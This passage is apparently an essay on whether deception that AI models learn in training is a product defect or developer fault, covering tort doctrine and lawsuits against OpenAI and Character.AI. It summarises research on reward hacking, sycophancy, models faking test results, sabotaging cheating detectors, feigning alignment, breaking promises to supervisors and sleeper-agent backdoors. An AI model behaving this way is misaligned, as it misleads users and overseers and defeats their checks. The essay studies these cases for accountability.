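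After training, the wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their tests, which the programs passed. But the automatic reward depended only on running the code, so training can't have favoured unreadable code for confusing readers. A wrong program could therefore mislead evaluators both by passing their tests and by being hard to read, but only the first would count as deceptive under a training-history definition, because the second was a side effect.

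### The GPT-4o update

The best-known commercial case is less clear-cut. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed plainly bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

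OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

This may have been direct reward, but we can't tell from the ratings alone. A user who gives a thumbs-up to "your business plan is excellent" may believe it, in which case the reward depended on a false belief. Another user may know better and enjoy the compliment anyway. To tell these cases apart, OpenAI would have to find out whether users still approved of the praise after learning it was undeserved.

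The causal evidence is also weaker than in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, and thought they might have caused the problem in combination. Withdrawing the update reversed all the changes together, so it could not show which were responsible. The case is more informative about evaluation. A trial that measures whether users like a model will tend to favour a flattering one, and Wen and colleagues point out that spot checks by the developer's own staff may not help, because staff can be misled too.

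### When misleading comes along with something else

Soubki and colleagues ran the cleanest experiment on side effects. They trained small models on arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers, and found that a model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions depended on how often the suggestions in its training questions had been right. They trained copies of one model with suggestions that were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, and another with no suggestions, and ran each version three times. They then asked every model 512 questions twice, with a different wrong suggestion each time, and measured how far its answers followed the suggestion.

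The habit formed when the suggestions were right at least 50 percent of the time. When they were right 10 or 25 percent of the time, the effect stayed near zero, as it did without suggestions. A likely reason is that the questions had four options, so a blind guess is right 25 percent of the time. A model that can't do the sum gains nothing by following suggestions that are right that often, but it doubles its expected reward by following ones that are right half the time.

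The developer's choice of training questions plainly caused this behaviour. But no evaluator was fooled, so the training-history definition would not count the resulting errors as deceptive. This is a problem for anyone who sees the definition as a way to judge the developer's training process, because that process fully explains the errors and the definition still doesn't cover them.

Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an output shows the unwanted trait. This works only if the developer has noticed the trait and can measure it.

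Scoring rules can also encourage bluffing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students taking an exam that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a blank. A student with a 30 percent chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance. Most of the influential benchmarks they reviewed score models this way.

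Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t at 0.75 the deduction is 3 points, and a guess with a 60 percent chance of being right earns

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

on average, so it is better to say "I don't know". The case for this remedy is mathematical, and does not come from retraining a model and counting its errors.

Confident wrong answers are a side effect of scoring in which the examiner has an answer key and gives credit only for right answers. They persist because guessing sometimes produces right answers. *AI Deception* would also classify most of them as hallucination, since the system gains nothing from the listener's mistake. If the examiner had no answer key and gave credit for sounding sure, the same bluffing would be rewarded directly. The behavior might look the same to users in both cases.

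### When cheating spreads

Some side effects are much worse than the behaviour that earned the reward. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied reward hacking, or scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where those tricks worked. One trick ended the test program early with a signal that everything had passed.

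The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to the programming rewards. It went along with requests from malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims, and sabotaged code meant to detect the kind of cheating it had learned.

In the study, training directly rewarded the faked test results because the scoring program counted failures as successes. The sabotage was a side effect that nobody had rewarded. A tribunal using the training-history definition could call the faked results deceptive, but it would have trouble saying the same about the sabotage, which most people would find more alarming. It might define the "kind" of output broadly enough to cover both, for example as "outputs that defeat the developer's checks". But then almost any misbehaviour could count as deceptive because training had rewarded a different one.

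Three changes to the training reduced the wider misbehaviour. The first was to prevent the cheating. The second was to make the safety training more varied, since training on ordinary chat conversations improved the model's behaviour in chat but left problems in tasks where it acted more independently. The third was to tell the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It went on cheating, but the wider misbehaviour fell sharply.

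The third result complicates the second premise. A change to the instructions altered what else the model learned, although the tasks, the scoring and the cheating stayed much the same. So the instructions matter as well as reward design and evaluation practices, and an investigator who examined only the scores could miss the decisive choice. The technique does not always work, however. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which it still led to undesirable behaviour.

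### Models that follow their grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, asked whether training makes models track the grader (evaluator) itself. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it predicts the grader will reward. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model acts like a well-behaved one when the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants.

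The researchers therefore generated thousands of fictitious documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, in which the grader preferred one thing and users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Comparing the copies' behaviour showed whose preference the model followed. Most of the documents concerned trivial matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks.

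They first checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in most tests, though it did less well with the model trained to please users. They then applied it to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capability and included no safety training. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 programming evaluations, grew as training went on. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against European law, the results changed comparatively little over the same training. That makes it less likely that the later models had simply become better at absorbing documents.

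In a test of honesty, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demanded honesty, or the reverse. Each model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, though breaking the promise would let it finish its programming task. The early-stage model broke its promise 40 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 24 percent of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For the late-stage model the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

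The late-stage model was already breaking promises at roughly the 87 percent rate before it read any of the documents, so they did not teach it to do so. The change came from the documents about an honest grader, which lowered the rate. This is partly encouraging, but it suggests that the model's honesty depended on what it had learned about the grader and might not last if that changed.

More training of this sort went with more sensitivity to the grader, but this finding compares stages of one run rather than two reward designs, so it doesn't show that reward design produces deception. Højmark and colleagues came closer by testing two models that others had trained to cheat for reward, alongside the unmodified originals. On one question of programming style, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI,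 and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5, another open model. Training that rewards cheating apparently makes models more attentive to graders in general, though by very different amounts.

These experiments suggest that the broken promises are a side effect. They don't show that o3's training ever rewarded a broken promise for fooling a grader. It may have, and OpenAI's records might show whether it did, but a general habit of doing what scores well could produce the same behaviour in a situation that never came up in training. Reward-seeking isn't itself deception, since following a grader's preference about quotation marks deceives nobody.

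vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and did not find the effect. This counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes models follow their graders, though one failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 results.

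### Why variety might make it worse

Theorists have begun to ask which training choices matter. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), whose lead author is Teun van der Weij, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. Such measurements could help test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative, such as the argument in *Physics of RL* that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

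A simplified calculation shows why that might happen. Suppose a training run makes 1,000 adjustments, spread evenly over ten kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind can be reinforced at most 100 times, while a general habit of working out what the grader rewards could be reinforced 1,000 times. If the same run is spread over 500 kinds of task, each narrow habit can be reinforced at most twice, but the general habit could still be reinforced 1,000 times.

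In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking eventually prevails if training is varied enough, even if it is very improbable at the start. On a log-log plot of starting probability against variety, the boundary between the cases where it prevails and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in starting probability requires about the same multiple of variety to offset it.

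If the same is true of commercial models, a developer could increase the risk of deception by varying the training, which is a standard way to make a model useful on unfamiliar tasks. In the experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues, however, more varied safety training helped. The toy model is compatible with that result, since the effect depends on what the varied tasks reward as well as how many there are. So a tribunal could hardly treat variety as a sign of good or bad practice.

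### Deception that no reward explains

Researchers can also make a model mislead people without rewarding it for doing so. Wen and colleagues describe two earlier examples. In one, Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to deceive people subtly. In the other, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that write subtly flawed programs when a certain trigger appears in the prompt. The sleeper agents learned from examples of the behaviour, without having to fool an evaluator. Their makers designed them to write code that would endanger anyone who relied on it, yet the training-history definition would not count their outputs as deceptive.

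A model can pick up deception by accident in the same way, because the human writing it learns from contains plenty of it. *AI Deception* lists such imitation among the basic sources of the problem. Imitation also complicates a definition based on training history. Suppose a second company trains its model to copy thousands of reports written by the coding agent from the test-report example. Some of these reports are false, and false reports became common because they fooled the first company's evaluators. No one has rewarded the second model for misleading anybody. Whether its false reports are deceptive depends on whether a training history can pass from one model to another through examples, which the definition leaves open.

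The most feared kind of deception may also arise without any reward for deceiving. *Framings of Deceptive Alignment* contrasts Goodhart deception with "consequentialist deception", in which a system acquires an objective during training and behaves well until it can safely pursue that objective. Such a system would produce good outputs throughout training, and an evaluator who checked every one would find nothing wrong. Its high scores would be correct, so it is hard to say that training reinforced the outputs because they misled. The discussion below the post warns against treating evidence of one kind of deception as evidence of the other, and the experiments on persuasive wrong answers do not show that today's models have hidden objectives.

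The difference also affects how developers look for deception. A probe is a small program used to classify what a model is doing from its internal activity. Earlier researchers had built one that identified the sleeper agents' flawed programs almost perfectly. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own trained programming model, it did little better than guessing. A developer that tests its detection tools only on deception it has planted may therefore be falsely reassured about the deception its rewards produce.

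### Rewarding honesty

If rewards can make models misleading, perhaps they can also make them honest. According to *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026), OpenAI tried this in 2026 by rewarding models for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction in realistic scenarios. The models improved on several tests of alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend).

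OpenAI did not release its training scenarios, so Samyani and Jozdien wrote their own and tried the method on open models. With GPT-OSS-20B, 100 rounds of training were enough to reproduce the main results. The model did better in areas that the training hadn't covered and was harder to corrupt with instructions to play a bad character. However, these results measure improvement across a range of traits rather than directly counting deceptive outputs.

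Rewarding truthfulness helps only to the extent that the evaluator can recognise the truth. In the true-correctness experiment, the evaluator could recognise it only because someone had already established the right answers.

Samyani and Jozdien got much weaker results on two other open models. They suspect that their scenarios weren't good enough for those models and that newer models have less room to improve. Success with one model is therefore poor evidence that the same change would have prevented deception in another, which makes it harder to prove in court that a safer design was available.

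## Is deception learned in training a design defect?

In product-liability cases, where an injured person sues the maker or seller of a product, courts have been deciding for decades whether a safer design was available. When a machine hurts someone, its manufacturer tends to make a version of the developer's argument by talking about the choices its engineers faced. The judge then has to tell the jurors whether they are judging those choices or the machine.

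American courts often start from the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. A Restatement isn't binding until a court adopts it, but the vast majority of states have adopted section 402A of the Second Restatement (1965). It makes a seller pay for physical harm from a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to its user, even if the seller took all possible care. Lawyers call this strict liability. Lawfare traces it to the rise of mass production, when, as Justice Roger Traynor put it, manufacturing processes became inaccessible to the general public and were often valuable secrets. Most commercial training runs are also inaccessible to the public and are often valuable secrets.

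### Three kinds of defect

Section 2 of the Third Restatement (1998), which CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reprints for law students, divides defects into three kinds:

- A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was.
- It has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving that alternative out makes the product not reasonably safe.
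- It has a warning defect when reasonable instructions or warnings could have done the same, and leaving them out makes the product not reasonably safe.

The coding agent could have any of the three defects. If a download error corrupted one customer's copy so that it reported success at random, that copy would have a manufacturing defect. If the developer knew that the agent often reported success falsely but never told customers to rerun the tests, customers could complain about the missing warning. But when every copy falsely reports success because training rewarded such reports, the obvious complaint is about the design.

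### The loader and the forklift

In August 1970, Ray Barker was filling in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader on a steep building site in Santa Cruz, California. His load of lumber seemed to tip, his co-workers shouted at him to jump, and a piece of falling lumber hit him as he scrambled away. He argued that the loader should have had a seat belt, a roll bar and outriggers (arms that extend to the ground to steady a machine). The defence experts answered that the loader was stable on the terrain it was meant for and a seat belt would have slowed an operator's escape. The jury found against Barker, ten to two.

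In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), the Supreme Court of California reversed the verdict and set out two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, which most courts call risk-utility, the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. Jurors may consider how grave and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and that design's cost and drawbacks. Justia's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, a current California jury instruction, adds that a product that passes one test is still defective if it fails the other.

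The California judges required jurors to focus on "the product, not on the manufacturer's conduct". A company that took every reasonable precaution can still lose if the jury concludes with hindsight that the design was unsafe. The judges put the burden of proof on the maker because evidence about feasibility and cost is technical and mostly in the maker's hands. That rule would help someone suing an AI developer, since the developer holds the reward code, the audit logs and the computers needed to test an alternative.

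In the Michigan case, John Prentis, the parts foreman at a car dealership, broke his hip in April 1970. He was pulling a forklift by its handle when it surged and he lost his footing. The forklift tended to surge when its battery ran low, and had already gone through the garage door five or six times. Prentis's experts faulted the design for lacking a seat or platform for the operator.

In *Prentis v. Yale Manufacturing Co* (1984), the Supreme Court of Michigan called California's distinction between product and conduct "nothing more than semantic". In its view, jurors who weigh a design's dangers against its usefulness are judging the manufacturer's decision. The court compared this weighing to Judge Learned Hand's formula for negligence, under which a person is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. It therefore openly adopted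 a negligence test for design claims against manufacturers. It thought the test would reward careful companies, and that claimants should have to meet a higher standard because a verdict against a design in effect finds an entire product line defective.

*Prentis* is probably the best legal authority for a developer who wants a finding of deception to be about its process. But the Michigan judges also held that every claimant must show something wrong with the product itself. Their worry about condemning a product line makes sense only if the verdict is also about the products. If jurors decide that Yale made a bad design choice, they also decide that every forklift of that design is defective.

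Because the two courts disagree, a developer that audited its agent as carefully as anyone reasonably could might win in Michigan and lose in California. The timing of knowledge also matters. The Supreme Court of Michigan noted that under one version of the risk-utility test, a court asks whether the maker would have been negligent in selling the product if it had known of the danger at the time. Under another, the court compares the product's risk and usefulness as they appear at trial. Researchers are still discovering what reward training does to models, so the evidence could look quite different at trial than it did at the time of sale.

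### Which plan does the agent depart from?

California's judges in *Barker* also explained how to tell a manufacturing defect from a design defect. If one soda bottle in ten thousand explodes, comparing it with the others or with the maker's plans reveals the manufacturing defect. That comparison doesn't reveal a design defect, such as a company building all its earthmovers without rear-view mirrors, because each machine matches both the plans and the other machines.

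Comparing copies of the coding agent would also reveal nothing, because they all have the same weights. The result of comparing the agent with the developer's plan depends on what counts as the plan. If it is the training tasks, rewards and audit rate, the agent turned out as one would expect from it, and the defect is in the design. But suppose the developer has published a specification for the agent's behavior, including a promise that it will report test results truthfully. The agent departs from that plan on almost every failed task, which looks more like a manufacturing defect.

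Whether a defect is classified as a design defect or a manufacturing defect changes what the claimant must prove. Tiburicio Ledesma had driven his new Ford pickup about 4,100 miles when its rear axle assembly came apart and he hit two parked cars. A jury awarded him $215,380. In the judgment that CALI reprints, the Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because nobody had asked the jurors whether the truck deviated from Ford's "specifications or planned output". Without that question, they might have held Ford liable for the truck's design, and a design claim in Texas requires proof of a safer alternative.

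Someone injured after relying on a false test report would face these requirements, besides having to prove that the defect caused the injury:

| Type of claim | What the claimant must prove about the agent | What the claimant need not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect, Third Restatement | A foreseeable risk that a reasonable alternative, such as more audits, would have reduced | That the developer meant the agent to mislead |
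| Design defect, California risk-benefit test | That the injury resulted from the design | That the risks outweighed the benefits, since the developer must prove the opposite |
| Design defect, California consumer-expectations test | That the agent was less safe than an ordinary user would expect | How the developer trained it |
| Manufacturing defect | That the agent already departed from its specification when the developer released it | That a safer design existed, or that the developer was careless |

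I would be surprised if many courts accepted the manufacturing claim, although it is attractive because the claimant needs only the specification and some false reports. If a carmaker promises in a brochure that a car will not roll over and the whole model line does, engineers would say that the car is badly designed. The brochure might support a claim for false advertising, but it is not a plan that the factory failed to follow. A behavioural specification likewise describes the result the developer wants, and the reward design is the developer's attempt to get it.

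A habit shared by all copies of an agent is good evidence of a design defect but doesn't prove one, because the training may have departed from the developer's own plan. Suppose again that a contractor promised to rerun every test and secretly reran none. That would be like a factory using the wrong steel for a whole year, so that every car made that year had the same manufacturing defect.

### What the extra audits would cost

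Under the risk-utility test, the claimant's best argument might be that a better reward scheme would have cost little. In the test-report example, the developer audited 10 percent of reports and gave no reward for admitting failure, so false reports earned more. An alternative design would give 0.3 for an admission and audit 40 percent of reports. A false report would then earn 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, less than the 0.3 for admitting failure.

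Suppose training consists of one million episodes, each a single attempt at a task followed by a report, and rerunning the tests to audit one report costs 5 cents. Auditing 10 percent of the reports costs $5,000 and auditing 40 percent costs $20,000, so the better design costs $15,000 more.

*Risk-Utility Balancing in Design Defect Cases* reports a national survey of appellate decisions, which found that judges generally describe the test as if jurors should weigh everything good about a product against everything bad. The article argues that this description is wrong, and that jurors ordinarily make a much narrower comparison, a "microbalance" of the costs and benefits of the particular design feature. On that approach, the agent's usefulness as a programmer doesn't count in favour of the old audit rate, because the agent could be just as useful with more audits. The court would weigh the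 $15,000 against the harm that the better reward scheme would have prevented across all the agent's users, not just the claimant.

Suppose customers give the agent ten million tasks over its lifetime and it fails at 5 percent of them, or 500,000. Under the old rewards, it reports falsely on 99 percent of its failures. If the new rewards keep that rate at its original 2 percent, they prevent 485,000 false reports. The extra audits are then worth their $15,000 cost if the average false report does more than about 3 cents of harm. Even if only one false report in a million led to an injury costing $1 million, the average harm would be $1 per report, and the expected harm prevented would be $485,000.

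The developer could reply that the better scheme weakens the incentive to solve tasks. Suppose a real success scores 1, an admitted failure scores 0.3, and the agent has a chance q of solving a task. An honest agent that tries earns 0.3 + 0.7q on average, while one that gives up at once and admits it earns 0.3. Trying therefore gains the agent 0.7q, which is 30 percent less than the q it would gain if admitted failures scored 0. The agent might end up less skilled, and a jury could count that against the scheme.

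A claimant might then suggest keeping the old audit rate and deducting 10 points for an exposed falsehood. False reports would earn an average of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 points, and the developer would not have to pay for extra audits. But this works smoothly only because the audits in the example never make mistakes. If real audits sometimes marked true reports as false, a 10-point penalty might teach the agent to report failures that hadn't happened.

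The cost of an audit matters much more than these refinements. Rerunning tests is cheap, but if each check took $50 of an expert's time, the same 300,000 extra audits would cost $15 million, and they would be justified only if the average false report did at least about $31 of harm. The developer therefore has a better defence when a model's work is more expensive to check.

The harm figure may also be smaller than it looks, because product law compensates only some losses. Section 1 of the Third Restatement covers harm to persons or property. Most false test reports would lose a business some time and money, and courts usually leave purely financial losses to contract law. A false report about the software in an insulin pump would add far more to the figure than one about an online shop, although the agent learned the habit in the same way.

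A claimant under the Third Restatement would also have to show that the alternative rewards would have worked. The mixed results that Samyani and Jozdien got from rewarding honesty suggest that this would be harder than the arithmetic makes it look. The most convincing evidence would be a second training run with the alternative rewards, which few injured people could afford.

### Judging the agent by its performance

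Comparing an agent with a better reward scheme, or with its developer's specification, means measuring it against a document. An alternative is to ask only whether the product performed badly. Geistfeld (2026) argues for this approach in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, a commentary published by the ALI. According to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Geistfeld is also one of the two reporters, or lead drafters, of the institute's project on AI.

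The Third Restatement defines a malfunction as a departure from what the maker plainly intended. That works for an airbag, because engineers specify the physical conditions in which it must inflate. If it inflates in those conditions and a passenger is still hurt, the airbag has not malfunctioned. But developers typically give AI systems safety goals such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". Any crash then departs from what the developer intended, however good the system is. Developers become strictly liable whenever a safety measure fails, which Geistfeld calls a "perfection tax" on the measures that reduce harm. A developer who promised that the coding agent would report truthfully would be worse off than one who promised nothing.

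Geistfeld proposes returning to what he considers the original meaning of section 402A. A product would be defective if it malfunctioned in a way that frustrated consumers' expectations. An adequate warning of inherent dangers would lower those expectations, so a rare failure would not automatically be a defect. This would reverse a controversial change. FindLaw's *The 3rd Restatement of Torts* explains that the Third Restatement dropped consumer expectations as an independent test for design defects. But consumer expectations never disappeared completely from the law. *Restatement Third, Torts* points out that courts everywhere still let some claimants prove a defect from the way a product failed, without identifying which kind of defect it was.

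Geistfeld's test seems to suit trained deception fairly well. No ordinary customer expects an agent to report 99 percent of its failures as successes, but a customer who had read a proper warning might expect occasional false reports. The test also wouldn't require anyone to interpret the weights. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes strict liability for all AI harms but grants that its appeal is understandable, partly because it is hard to see how anyone could prove a neural network defective.

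The test also does not depend on why the habit formed, so it would give the same result for the two companies' identical models, even though one company rewarded convincing reports and the other rewarded short ones. If safety is what matters, this is an advantage over the training-history definition.

The consumer-expectations test is weak because expectations can be too low. If every coding agent lied about its tests, customers would learn to expect it. California's judges had already refused to let "the low esteem in which the public might hold a dangerous product" reduce its maker's responsibility. They kept the risk-benefit test partly for cases where users have no idea how safe a product could be, as is surely true of most users of AI. A developer also shouldn't be able to excuse a false report with a small-print warning about mistakes if $15,000 of audits would have prevented it, because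 such a report is hardly an inherent danger.

### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product and treats a product as defective if it does not provide the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. People can be entitled to more safety than they have learned to expect, so this test helps with the problem of low expectations. A court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design, its foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after its release. The claimant doesn't have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, although evidence of one would presumably help.

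The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December, which had left products released that day uncovered. EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and the 1985 directive still governs earlier products.

Developers who lose the argument about expectations can try the development-risk defence. They escape liability if they prove that no one could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. For software that the developer can still update, the relevant period continues for as long as it keeps that control, so a method for detecting the defect that researchers publish a year after release could defeat the defence. Member states may also remove the defence for specific categories of product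 if they can justify this in the public interest.

The developer in the test-report example could hardly use this defence. If the agent failed a fifth of its million training tasks, about 20,000 of the developer's 100,000 audits would have covered failed tasks, and once the habit had spread, nearly all of those would have exposed a false report. The defence is more plausible for habits that appear only in situations nobody thought to test. Højmark and colleagues needed thousands of invented documents to show how far o3's honesty depended on what it had learned about its grader. Before such a test existed, a developer might truthfully have said that this dependence was undiscoverable.

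Many people misled by the coding agent could not use the European Union's directive. It compensates individuals for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data, but excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. A freelance programmer who lost a client's database because of a false report would probably have to sue under another law.

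### Chatbots in court

Courts have only begun to apply these doctrines to AI. The best-known decision came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which concerned Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, and alleged that the app's design was responsible. The defendants replied that the app was a service, not a product.

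In May 2025 Judge Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, the judge held that the app was a product "so far as" the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions" within it. The alleged defects included failing to check users' ages and giving them no way to report problems. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* stresses that the judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, and so decided only whether the claims could succeed if the allegations were true. Google, which supplied the app's computing and had allegedly built the first version of the app's underlying model, remained in the case as the alleged maker of a component. Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads* describes the ruling as one of a growing number that allow product claims against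 apps and online platforms.

Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls Judge Conway's distinction between defects and expression illusory, because no one can discuss what is wrong with an app without discussing what it does. Trained deception is a hard case for the distinction because the sentence "all tests pass" is an expression, while the reward that made it common is a design choice. A claimant would have to sue over the reward, but the reward was dangerous only because of what the sentence means. Still, a fuel gauge that reads full when the tank is empty is plainly defective, even though only its message is wrong. A test report seems closer to a fuel gauge than to a conversation with a fictional character.

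No jury decided whether the design in *Garcia* was defective. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and the court dismissed the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle several similar suits.

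Other claimants' allegations are closer to trained deception. In the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), Allan Brooks alleges that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic", and that his mental health crisis was the predictable result. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) blames a death on deliberate decisions about GPT-4o's design. Watwe's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes another California case, in which an anonymous claimant sues for design defect, failure to warn and negligence.

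Florida sued Altman and several OpenAI companies on 1 June 2026 (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Complaint*, 2026). According to ArcaMax, the state alleges that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to agree with users because longer conversations produce more data and subscriptions. Its claims include product liability and negligence. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* notes that the complaint also describes how the models learned from human trainers by reinforcement learning. But Florida doesn't allege that training rewarded ChatGPT for fooling an evaluator, as the training-history definition requires. A model that flatters people because flattery keeps them talking may never have earned such a reward. A product claim doesn't require one, since a harmful behavior can make a design defective regardless of what training rewarded.

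Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about the safety of harmful products (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users, and raise the danger of "rogue" agents that act deceptively against their users' intentions. Iowa has a separate count about the company's testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to improve them (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

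These suits rely heavily on consumer protection law, as AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports. They mainly accuse the company of deception, as the title of the Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* shows. A company can mislead customers about a well-designed product, or sell a deceptive one while describing it accurately. A ruling that OpenAI overstated its safety would therefore leave open whether any of its models was deceptive.

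In a case about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Foreseeability also matters to design claims, because the Third Restatement counts only foreseeable risks, but the relevant risk is usually more general than one person's plans. The developer of the coding agent need only foresee that someone will rely on a false report, not which customer will.

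### Who pays, and who has to be hurt

When a design-defect claim succeeds, the maker has to pay because its product was found defective. This fits the weak conclusion that a finding of deception includes a finding about the developer's training process. Under the risk-utility test in particular, jurors can't find the coding agent defective without considering the developer's rewards and audits.

The strong conclusion, that the finding is about the developer's process and not the system, fits product law badly. Barker sued the company that leased out the loader as well as the one that designed it. Section 1 of the Third Restatement makes commercial distributors liable along with manufacturers, and the European Union's directive does the same for companies that import defective products from outside the EU. A business that only resells the coding agent could therefore have to pay damages because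 of a reward scheme it never saw. Its liability makes sense if the defect is in the agent it sells, but would be hard to explain if the defect were a fact about the developer alone.

Product law is also a poor guide to red lines because it requires a victim. If the coding agent misled its developer for a year but the developer discovered this before releasing it, nobody could bring a product claim. The red line proposed in Beijing is meant for such cases, in which a system misleads its designers or regulators about what it can do, ideally before anyone is hurt. Public authorities can sometimes act that early. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over allegedly deceptive safety claims and models that could put the public at risk, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance covers interference with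 rights that everyone shares, and a state that relies on it doesn't have to find an injured customer.

Under the risk-utility test, a developer can also argue that preventing the deception would have cost too much. If each audit costs $50, the better reward scheme in the example costs $15 million and prevents $485,000 of expected harm, so a jury could reasonably find that the agent has no design defect. But a red line is supposed to hold whatever the benefits, so an agent that had learned in the same way to mislead its designers about its ability to build weapons would still breach it.

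## Is the developer at fault if nobody meant to reward deception?

A developer whose agent breaches a red line can't plead that preventing the deception was too expensive, but it may still say that nobody at the company meant to reward deception, and often that will be true. Legal blame usually depends on what the engineers wanted, noticed or should have noticed, and training records don't show any of these.

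### Four developers with the same bad habit

Four hypothetical developers each build the coding agent from the test-report example and score its reports as in that example. Each ends up with an agent that reports 99 percent of its failures as successes.

At the first company, the head of sales has found that customers renew more often when the reports are cheerful. She asks the engineers to keep audits at 10 percent so that the agent will go on claiming success, and they do. This developer intends the agent to have the habit and customers to believe its reports. A research team that cultivated the habit only to study it would not intend customers to believe the reports.

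At the second company, nobody wants false reports. In the third week of training, an engineer reads the audits of failed tasks, finds a false report in nearly every one, and writes to her manager that the evaluator is accepting the agent's reports without checking them. The release is two weeks away, and the manager lets training continue. That is recklessness, which roughly means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead without a good reason. Just knowing that the evaluator can be fooled wouldn't be enough. Every developer that pays for audits knows that, and it would be perverse if the audits made it look worse than a rival that never thought about the problem.

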